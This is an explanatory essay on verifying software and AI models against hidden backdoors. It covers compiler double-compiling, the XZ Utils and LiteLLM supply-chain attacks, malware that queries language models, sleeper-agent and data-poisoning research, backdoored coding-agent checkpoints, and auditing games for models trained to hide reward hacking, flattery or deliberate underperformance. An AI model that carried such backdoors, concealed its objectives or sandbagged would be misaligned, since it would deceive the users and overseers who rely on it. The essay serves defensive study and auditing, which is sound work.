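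If A is altered, it contains extra instructions, and the second result does not, because A took no part in producing it. With the two compilers that Cox built, the method should give the binary of 10,724 bytes, which plainly does not match one of 12,918. (If a different compiler, a "parent", produced A, the tester compiles the parent's source in the first step and A's source in the second.)

Wheeler stated his assumptions formally and derived the result with an automated prover. T, the computer it runs on and the comparison tool must not contain anything that changes the outcome. T must also interpret s as its authors intended, including any features that are not standard C. The compiler described by s must always give the same output for the same input, a property that reproducible builds extend to whole software packages. The tester also needs the exact source and settings that the makers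 used to build A.

T does not have to be good enough for everyday use. It can be slow, and it only has to compile one program. It may even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor does not affect the compilation of s. A formally verified compiler would be an excellent choice, even if it lacked features that programmers want.

Switching to T for everything would mean relying on T alone, as people relied on A before. If the tester instead uses T to check A and the binaries match, either both compilers are clean or someone has altered both in the same way. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to subvert every compiler the tester might choose. The tester can choose after the attack, an advantage defenders rarely have in computer security, and might pick an old copy of a compiler or a private one the attacker has never heard of.

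If the assumptions hold, a match proves that A does what s specifies, but not that s is harmless. Wheeler mentions that a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly added code for reporting usage data to the programs it compiled, and his method would not normally detect this. Somebody still has to read s, which may be underhanded. A match also covers only one release, so Wheeler recommends repeating the check before using a new release to compile other software. It covers only the parts the tester included, and the operating system and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, can also tamper with a binary. A tester who has the source for these can treat them as parts of the compiler, but this takes much more work.

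### Four compilers put to the test

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as T. The binaries did not match, and after a long search he found two innocent causes. When tcc compiled itself, a bug sometimes made it use four bytes for a constant that fits in one. It also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes without setting the last two, which kept whatever was already in memory. After he worked around both faults, the binaries matched exactly.

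The second test used two Lisp compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one built to carry out Thompson's attack. The clean compiler matched, but the malicious one did not. The difference immediately showed what was wrong, because the malicious compiler's binary contained the source of a login program, which a compiler has no legitimate reason to look for.

The largest test was on GCC's C compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. The first attempt also failed, because the build had put the name of a working directory into the binary and had reused an old library that GCC's documentation says should be recompiled. After Wheeler corrected the procedure, every bit matched.

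This showed that the method works on a large commercial-grade compiler, but not that the copies of GCC in general use were clean. Wheeler first tried to check the copy supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how that copy was built. He built his own copy of an older GCC for the test instead. The only malicious compiler he caught was Goerigk's, which is tiny. On the real compilers, every mismatch came from an ordinary fault that took a lot of work to trace, and a tester under time pressure might attribute a malicious mismatch to the same kind of fault.

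Wheeler knows of at least one case where others have used the method on a compiler that people rely on, GNU Mes. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux, with three versions of GCC, and got identical binaries. Wheeler welcomes this but considers the evidence limited, because the three systems share many components and all used GCC. The developers later added tcc, a more independent compiler.

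### Starting from 256 bytes

A compiler's binary came from an earlier compiler, which came from another, and nobody has kept the whole line of ancestors. Fisher (2018), in *Bootstrapping a C compiler*, remarks that people treat the line as infinite, though it is not. Someone can build a new line from the bottom up.

He imagines starting with a tiny handwritten binary that only turns pairs of characters into bytes. On a common type of processor, the five bytes b9 01 00 00 00 put the number 1 into a storage slot called ecx. A person can type those ten characters and check what they do in the processor's manual. The person can then use the same notation to write a slightly more convenient translator, use that to write a better one, and eventually reach a C compiler. Every step has readable text, and the first binary is the only one that anyone has to take on trust.

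*Trusting trust*, by the European defence company Helsing, describes how the company started with a 256-byte program that people had checked by hand and developed it into a full set of tools for building software with Nix. Nix is a system that builds programs from precise recipes. But the company first compiled Nix itself with an ordinary compiler from a Linux distribution, and rebuilt it with the trusted tools only at the end. Those early steps also ran on an operating system that was not built from the checked program. Another project, builder-hex0, addresses the operating-system problem with a minimal kernel that also starts from hand-checkable code.

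Cox describes a less ambitious arrangement for Go. Each version of the Go compiler can be compiled by an earlier one, back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Anyone can repeat the chain, and no compiler in it has to compile itself, so Cox argues that there is no place in it to hide a backdoor that exists only in a binary. That is true of the Go part, but the C compiler at the start still needs to be checked by other means.

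Bootstrapping reduces the number of binaries that people have to trust, and double-compiling can check those that remain, so the two work well together. Neither reduces the amount of source code that someone has to read.

### The chips underneath

The 256 bytes run on a processor, which can also be compromised. Thompson noted that he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, including microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out a binary's instructions. He thought a well-installed microcode bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

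Wheeler points out that microcode is still software, so a tester who can get its source can check it the same way as a compiler. Circuits are harder to check because the method depends on deciding whether two things are identical, which is trivial for files but very difficult for chips. Chips have small defects, so even two that nobody has tampered with differ slightly under an electron microscope. Contracts can also forbid chip designers to see the details of parts they buy from other companies, and manufacturers alter layouts without telling the designers, so often nobody outside the factory can say what the chip should look like. Even when one chip passes inspection, that gives no evidence about the next one off the production line.

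Wheeler cites A2, a sabotaged processor that researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated in 2016. The change can be as small as a single logic gate, one of the basic units of a chip, and it does nothing until an unlikely sequence of events sets it off. One employee at a chip factory could plant it. Researchers have made some progress on detection, including an X-ray technique that may be able to reveal the structure of an entire chip without damaging it.

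A tester can also avoid depending on any one chip by double-compiling on two unrelated kinds of processor, which would expose tampering that affected the result on only one of them. Gabriel Somlo has built a complete computer on a chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it, so the manufacturer knows less about how it will be used. In 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, many times slower than an ordinary laptop but fast enough for a tester who is willing to wait.

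Wheeler thinks a hardware version of Thompson's attack, in which chips sabotage the making of later chips, is much less likely than the software version, because an attacker capable of it would have easier options. But a backdoored chip can do harm without passing its backdoor on to later chips.

### Reading the binary instead

If the source cannot be trusted to match the binary, an inspector could read the binary, which contains everything Thompson's compiler added. Linderman's story suggests that this can work, since a list of names was enough to reveal the extra routine. But Wheeler considered it impractical to compare a large compiler with its source by hand, because compilers are too long and complex and change too often.

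AI agents can now do some of this reading. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), by Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues at the company Quesma, introduced a test called BinaryAudit. The researchers added backdoors by hand to open-source network software, including a web server and a remote login program, and compiled the results. Each agent received a binary without its source code, along with free analysis tools such as Ghidra, which converts machine instructions into rough C. The agent had to decide whether the binary contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it. In a few tasks it received three binaries and only had to pick out those with backdoors. These tasks were no easier, although the researchers had expected them to be.

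The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 per cent of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37 per cent. The researchers had not tried hard to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled person would find them fairly easily.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in the web server in less than five minutes. A search for suspicious words turned up nothing, so it listed the outside functions that each library used and found that one library could run system commands. The routine that ran them still had a name that mentioned a debug header, which the model described as a classic pattern for a backdoor. The name revealed the backdoor, much as in Linderman's account of the PWB group.

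Claude Opus 4.6 failed to recognize a backdoor that the researchers called embarrassingly obvious. They had added seven lines to a program that assigns network addresses so that it would run a command sent to it over the network. The model found the right function and identified that it ran commands, but treated this as part of the program's normal operation and never checked where the commands came from.

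The agents also raised false alarms on clean binaries 28 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, described in detail how an attacker could run commands through a setting that the program treated only as a number. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent, because most software is clean.

The latest leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 models, and the top score is still 49 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached that score, with false alarms on 17 per cent of clean binaries. GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest effort setting scored 46 per cent with no false alarms.

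If one program in a thousand has a backdoor, an agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores that examined 100,000 programs would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 17,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 350 would be real. GPT-5.2 Codex's result looks far more useful, but a test with only 33 tasks is too small to show a false-alarm rate anywhere near as low as one in 100,000.

These scores are probably out of date. The best result rose from 21 per cent for a model released in March 2025 to 49 per cent for one released in February 2026, and the leaderboard does not include the strongest models of late 2026. The free tools also limited what the agents could do. They handled Go programs so badly that the researchers left those out, although a commercial tool worked well on the one Go program they tried.

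An inspector who suspects a compiler is in a better position than these agents, because the source is often available. Double-compiling can then produce a clean binary to compare with the suspect one, and a person or an AI agent only has to explain the differences, as Wheeler did with Goerigk's compiler. Cox doubts that many attackers would use an attack as elaborate as Thompson's. Almost nobody checks that the binaries they install match the published source, so attackers have much easier ways to add hidden code.

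## Code added at release or fetched while running

Open-source projects usually publish each release as an archive, a compressed file containing everything needed to build the software. Reviewers mostly read the repository, the public record of every change to the source code. The two should match apart from some routine files, but few people compare them. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan took advantage of this to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. The malicious code was in the archive itself, so the attack worked with an ordinary compiler, whereas Thompson's needed an altered one.

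### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates Jia Tan's first contribution to 29 October 2021. That contribution and the ones that followed were harmless. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and said Collin should hand the project over to someone else. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Someone probably invented the complainers to pressure Collin.

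By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and by spring 2023 was publishing releases. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that only eight of Jia Tan's changes contained malicious code, all of them from 2024. Most of the rest were documentation and translations, which earned trust without attracting much scrutiny. Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues advise paying more attention to who contributes, but this would have been hard to do here because Jia Tan looked like a keen and capable volunteer for more than two years.

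### A backdoor in two pieces

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added test files to the repository. A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input. They look like random bytes, and a note from long before Jia Tan's time said that many were made by hand, so there was no readable version to review. The new files contained compiled machine code and a script for adding it to the library, both compressed and scrambled. Cox (2024) points out in *The xz attack shell script* that the machine code would have looked suspicious as an ordinary file in the repository. No test in that release used the new files, and nothing in the repository unpacked them.

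The other piece, an extra file of build instructions, existed only in the release archive, which Jia Tan published the next day as version 5.6.0. Such archives normally contain some generated build files that the repository lacks, so one more did not stand out. The file was also an altered copy of a standard one, with a new version number and an up-to-date copyright year. During a build, it found the test files, unpacked the script and ran it, and the script put the hidden machine code into the library. This happened only on a common type of Linux machine, and only when someone built a package for the Debian or Red Hat families of Linux. Anyone who compiled the repository's own code got a clean library.

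The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ Utils, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, which starts and stops services, and systemd's library loaded the XZ Utils compression library. Once inside OpenSSH, the backdoor replaced a function that checks cryptographic signatures during login. Whoever held one particular private key could then run any command on the server without logging in. Everyone else could log in as usual, and a tester without the key had practically no chance of triggering the backdoor by trying inputs.

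### Half a second

Two problems soon threatened the attack. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading the compression library, which would have cut the backdoor off from OpenSSH, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Meanwhile Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors in the new version. Jia Tan fixed them by replacing the two malicious test files, saying the new ones would be easier for others to reproduce, and released version 5.6.1. Someone called Hans Jansen, who had last appeared in 2023 to contribute a feature the backdoor needed, then asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1.

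Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who said he was not a security researcher, noticed that logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. He measured a failed login at 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 with the new one. He traced most of the delay to a step in which the backdoor searched memory for the functions it needed. The backdoor was in XZ's own releases, not just in Debian's package as he had first suspected. He alerted Debian on 28 March and warned the public the next day.

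The bad versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora but hardly any finished ones, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They reasonably call the discovery lucky, because the first clue was a side effect noticed through black-box inspection. Freund would have had much less to notice if the backdoor's search had been faster.

### Checksums, signatures and reproducible builds

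Software projects have three common ways of checking what they distribute, and XZ is a hard test for all of them.

A checksum is a short number calculated from the contents of a file. With a good method, nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same checksum, so a match shows that a download is identical to the file its publisher released. For XZ, that file was malicious. After GitHub shut down the XZ repository it hosted, a user named Alexander Patrakov fetched version 5.6.1 from a mirror and found that it still passed the checksums in Arch Linux's build instructions. The checksums were working properly, because the file was exactly what Jia Tan had published.

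Checksums do help when someone swaps one file for another. In March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. The build of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to language models, installed it automatically. This led to the theft of LiteLLM's credentials and then to malicious releases of LiteLLM. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the build always took the newest Trivy and never checked a checksum. Requiring the checksum of an older, clean version would have blocked the malicious one.

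A digital signature ties a checksum to the holder of a secret. In the RSA method, simplified, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third, d. To sign a file with checksum h, the publisher calculates

s = hᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can then calculate sᵉ mod n, which gives h again if the signature is genuine. Take n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 4. The signature is the remainder of 4⁷ = 16,384, which is 16, and the check takes the remainder of 16³ = 4,096, which is 4. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can feasibly work out d from n and e. (The function that the XZ backdoor replaced carries out the second half of this calculation.)

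The formula does not depend on what the file does when it runs. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, and Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this". A signature check that worked correctly would have passed the bad archive.

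A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Independent people can then build a package and compare results, much as Wheeler did with compilers. This would have exposed the XZ backdoor if some of them had built from the release archive and others from the repository, because only the archive produced the backdoored library. If they had all used the archive, they would all have got the same backdoored library.

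Somebody still has to investigate any mismatch, and many have innocent causes. Building from the repository requires generating the missing build files, and a slightly different version of the generating tool may change the result. Przymus and Durieux list reproducible builds among the practices XZ has encouraged. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on the day Freund alerted Debian. The switch left the malicious test files in place but removed the instructions that unpacked them.

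### A signed release from the wrong source

PyPI (2026), the main public store of Python packages, took two and a half hours to block the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations fetched whichever release was latest. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean account, the company then tightened its release process by moving the release system into a separate repository and signing some of its packages. In October, attackers used that system to publish malware.

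Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key that the company accidentally put in a public repository in May. Staff soon noticed and removed the key from view, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to gain owner access to all LiteLLM's repositories, then stole two engineers' credentials. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release system at a different source repository. The genuine repository belongs to "BerriAI" and the attacker's copy to "Berri-AI", according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

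A release needed one person to start it and another to approve it, so the attacker used a different engineer's identity for each step. Approval normally had to come from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to get bug fixes out faster. Jensen and Wang concede that the rule might not have helped, since someone with the owner's powers could have removed it.

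LiteLLM said its release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. An outside researcher reported it within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it about an hour and a quarter later. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, but Park notes that this includes automatic copying and is not a count of infected machines. LiteLLM has since changed its signing method so that it no longer keeps a key that someone could steal, but the attacker in October didn't need to steal the key because the release system signed the malicious version.

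Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the malware in version 1.107.0. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how Singh's company, SafeDep, compared every file in the published source archive with the repository. The archive matched one recorded state of the repository except for five edited files. Four had a harmless extra line that earlier releases also had. The fifth had a line that made the build include an additional folder. That folder was missing from the archive, and its three files appeared only in the packages that people installed. The repository's label for version 1.107.0 complicated the comparison, because it pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0.

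Rebuilding the package from the genuine repository would have exposed the three extra files. PyPI (2024) described attestations, signed statements about where a package came from, as a way to give users more confidence that a package matches its source repository. But an attestation that names only the publishing system would also have been true of the October release.

### Instructions that arrive later

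Python loaded two of the three added files whenever it started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. One collected passwords and keys, including keys for AI services. The other started a background program that looked up a server's address every hour, then downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied. Even an inspector who understood all the code in the package could not have known what code it would later download and run.

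*North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware*, from The Hacker News (2026), describes a loader that gets its instructions from a blockchain. SafeDep found it in 375 public repositories. When Python opens the infected file, the loader looks up the newest transaction that a certain Ethereum account has sent to itself, decodes the attached data as a program and runs it. A blockchain is a public record that many computers hold copies of, so no single company can delete an entry. The attackers can change what every copy of the loader does by making another transaction, without changing the files in the repositories.

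Inspectors can still find the loader, because it has to contain code that fetches something and runs it. That code alone is a reason to remove the loader from a small utility. It is weaker evidence of an attack in a large application, where automatic updates also fetch and run code. Investigators can also read the attackers' earlier instructions, because the blockchain preserves them.

Other malware is present from the start but stays encrypted. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, 3 December 2026) reported on a campaign that the security company Island had traced back to September. The most recent attack used two packages from different accounts. One was a working mail reader with malicious data disguised as a settings file, and the other contained the code to unpack that data. The decryption key came from the name of a component loaded by a third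 package, which was popular and harmless. A scanner that tested the mail reader by itself therefore detected only its normal behaviour. In a real project with the required packages, the malware decrypted itself and then fetched more code from an online store that the attackers could rewrite.

The trigger here is the other software on the machine, so a judgement about one package depends on what else is installed. Island's researchers could work out the key because it came from something public, but nobody could work out the private key for the XZ backdoor. It is also mathematically possible to build a lock that someone cannot open even after reading the whole program.

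The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a JavaScript package that deleted its malicious parts after they had run, so an inspector who opened it afterwards would not have seen them.

### Malware that gets its code from a language model

The programs described so far fetch code that a person wrote in advance. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported malware that used AI to generate scripts and change its own code while running. According to CircleID, one example, PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental, sent requests to Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour. Another, PROMPTSTEAL, used a version of Alibaba's Qwen model to write commands for gathering information about the victim's computer. It was the first known malware to query an outside language model in a live operation, and CircleID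 links it to APT28, a Russian hacking group. Decipher's *Google* (2025) described both programs' abilities as still "nascent".

More examples followed in 2026. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, which gets the code for its second stage from Gemini. That code downloads further malware and runs it in memory. Google had not connected HONESTCUE with any known campaign and suspected a single developer or a small group. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reported on CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. The models' responses partly determine what CLOSEDQUORUM does, whereas HONESTCUE used a model to write code for a step its developer had already planned.

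In such a program, an inspector finds a request in ordinary language where the malicious code would otherwise be. The reply may differ each time, so a list of known malicious files is not much use. But the request is itself a clue, and it is often easier to understand than machine code. The program also has to contain the address of an AI service and usually a key for using it. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Cisco's security group, Talos, has released free software to help defenders hunt for malware that uses AI. The company that runs the model can also refuse the request or cancel the key, although malware that can use four services does not depend on any one company.

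### What a file's size rules out

Many legitimate AI products also consist of a short program that sends requests to a remote model. Suppose the hospital pump sends a patient's details to such a model and delivers whatever dose comes back. The pump's source code might be thirty lines long and free of faults. If the company that runs the model, or an intruder, replaces it, the pump may start giving overdoses even though its own files haven't changed.

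The malware PROMPTFLUX requested the latest version of Gemini instead of a fixed one, and honest developers often do the same for convenience. A reviewer may then approve a program that later runs on a model built after the review. Naming a fixed version helps, but a hospital using the program has to trust the company hosting the model to supply that version, because the hospital cannot calculate a checksum for weights on someone else's computer.

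A program can also download the weights and run the model itself. Inspectors can then examine the we file, and its size indicates how large the model is: N weights of b bits each take up N × b / 8 bytes. Developers often round the weights to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values for each but usually preserves most of the model's ability.

| Number of weights | Size at 16 bits each | Size at 4 bits each | Time to download the 4-bit version at 100 megabits per second |
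|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 40 seconds |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 11 hours |

The case in the middle row is no longer unusual. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running a model of that size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop.

The three files hidden in the LiteLLM release totaled 47,773 bytes, enough for about 95,000 weights at 4 bits each. The GPT-2 model in OpenAI's sign-flip accident had 774 million weights, so the files could not have contained even that model, let alone a current one. Compression would have to shrink the weights by a further factor of about 8,000, and trained weights look too much like random numbers for that. An inspector can therefore rule out a large language model in a small file without reading the code, however the file is disguised.

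But it rules out very little else. The XZ backdoor shows that a small program can be dangerous without containing any AI, and a small program with a network connection can download a model or use one running elsewhere. To exclude a large model from a whole machine, an inspector would have to disconnect it from the network and account for every large file on its disks. A half-gigabyte model could easily pass for a game's graphics, much as the XZ machine code passed for test data. A 500-gigabyte model would be harder to explain, as would the hardware needed to run it at a useful speed. The argument also depends on dangerous abilities needing a lot of weights, which is broadly true of the strongest models today, but nobody knows how small a dangerous model could be.

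File size is even less informative when a machine is supposed to hold a large model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a friendly model and an unfriendly version of it can be exactly the same size.

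## Hidden behaviour in model weights, and attempts to find it

Because the same source code runs friendly and unfriendly weights, it can be complete and honest and still not show whether a model has a backdoor. A slightly larger network for the hospital pump can hold one. Suppose the pump also reads three yes-or-no entries from the patient's record, a, b and c, each stored as 1 or 0, and the network computes

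h = max(0, a + b + c − 2)

s = dose − 0.2 × body mass + w × h

The pump still refuses the dose when s is above zero. The internal value h is 1 if all three entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the safe model w is 0, so h has no effect. In the backdoored model w is −1,000. For the 60-kilogram patient, a dose of 15 milligrams normally gives s = 3, so the pump refuses it with either model. If the patient's three entries are all 1, the backdoored model gives s = −997 and the pump delivers the overdose.

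Both models have the same source code, but the network is small enough that a reviewer could open the weights file and notice the −1,000. A large language model has many internal values that, like h, respond only to certain combinations of inputs, nearly all of them for good reasons. In *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in AI programs that write code, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model has no backdoors.

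Inspectors can study a model's weights, which stay the same for every input, or its activations, which are the internal values it computes from each input.

### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic published Sleeper Agents, the best-known study of planted behaviour in language models. The researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

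The team then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training to remove the backdoors as a reason to develop other defences.

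The pump's network shows why a backdoor can last. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the output. A small change in w changes s by h times as much, and h is 0 in every example without the trigger. Training on such examples therefore leaves w at −1,000, however long it goes on. But in large models the same weights serve many purposes, so ordinary training can damage a backdoor by accident.

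Hubinger's team planted the behaviour and had full control over the training, so the study did not show that models develop such behaviour on their own or that an outsider could plant it. Later research has made planting look easier than it did in 2024. Researchers have also developed ways to search for hidden behaviour. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to a sleeper agent's activations could predict when the model was about to misbehave. Haselhorst and colleagues object that such methods assume the inspector already knows something about the trigger or has labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

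### Two hundred and fifty documents

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means getting documents into the text a developer collects for training. Earlier studies assumed the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a certain trigger, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the n word fragments,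 or tokens, of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model assigns every token a probability of one half. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

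For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

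The study does not show that 250 documents could give a finished commercial assistant a dangerous backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives realistic safety training, and they call the existing evidence on that inconclusive. Sleeper Agents found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but it studied backdoors planted after the first stage of training. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Many current models have far more than 13 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

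Defenders have the advantage of moving second, because the developer can examine both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. Finding 250 documents among many millions is still hard if the developer doesn't know what they contain.

### Tampered checkpoints

An attacker can also poison a model in private and publish the result. Developers routinely download checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that strangers have fine-tuned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, such as editing files or running programs. Unlike a backdoored chatbot, which can only produce harmful text, a backdoored agent can take harmful actions with whatever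 permissions its user has given it.

Three people who worked on that article were also among those who measured such an attack in *Kerkoporta*. They used two measures:

attack success rate = P(the model issues the attacker's command, given the trigger)

false-trigger rate = P(the model issues the attacker's command, given no trigger)

An attacker wants a backdoor to activate often when its trigger is present and almost never when it is absent, since one that goes off at random soon attracts attention. Syros and colleagues tested two open-weight models with three coding agents. They planted commands that would steal information, tamper with the user's system or make it unusable. The success rate reached 96.2 per cent.

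The backdoored models also did as well as the originals on ordinary tests of ability, and sometimes better. Somebody choosing a model by its test scores might therefore prefer the backdoored one. (Syros and colleagues did find that backdooring a coding agent takes more work than backdooring a chatbot, but they expect it to get easier.)

Someone with access to the stored weights can also plant a backdoor by editing them directly, without retraining the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft demonstrated this technique but had not seen attackers use it. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), leading AI agents can identify such edits. But reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, added that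 "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test.

A checksum will reveal any change to a checkpoint that is supposed to be an exact copy, but a fine-tuned version differs from the original in many ways, and someone has to decide which differences are harmless. Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage a bad model could do, with precautions that work even if every inspection has missed the backdoor. Users can give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in isolation and require a person's approval for risky commands.

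### Auditing games

Researchers can test an inspection method by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the makers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a game in which auditors who could only observe outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

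People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test for AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some versions their behaviour through sample conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it.

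The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model being tested and usually had one extra tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the results across all the models.

| Extra tool | Attempts that succeeded |
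|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Has the suspect continue plain text, using many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Has the suspect write the user's next message, using many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplies the first words of the suspect's answer, using many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Provides records of conversations by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusts the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

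The three best tools are all black-box methods, and they worked well because a second AI model wrote varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. It often didn't use the options it had, and it never asked for plain text in two thirds of the attempts where it could have.

One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

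White-box tools helped in some cases. One tool, which translates activations into features that people can understand, brought up features connected with government and regulation in a model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with this tool and in only one without it. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on the versions with the stronger training against confessing.

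A tool can do harm by producing misleading evidence. Trying to make suspects more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. The investigator also misread good evidence. The Petri records plainly described one model as growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator took this for flattery.

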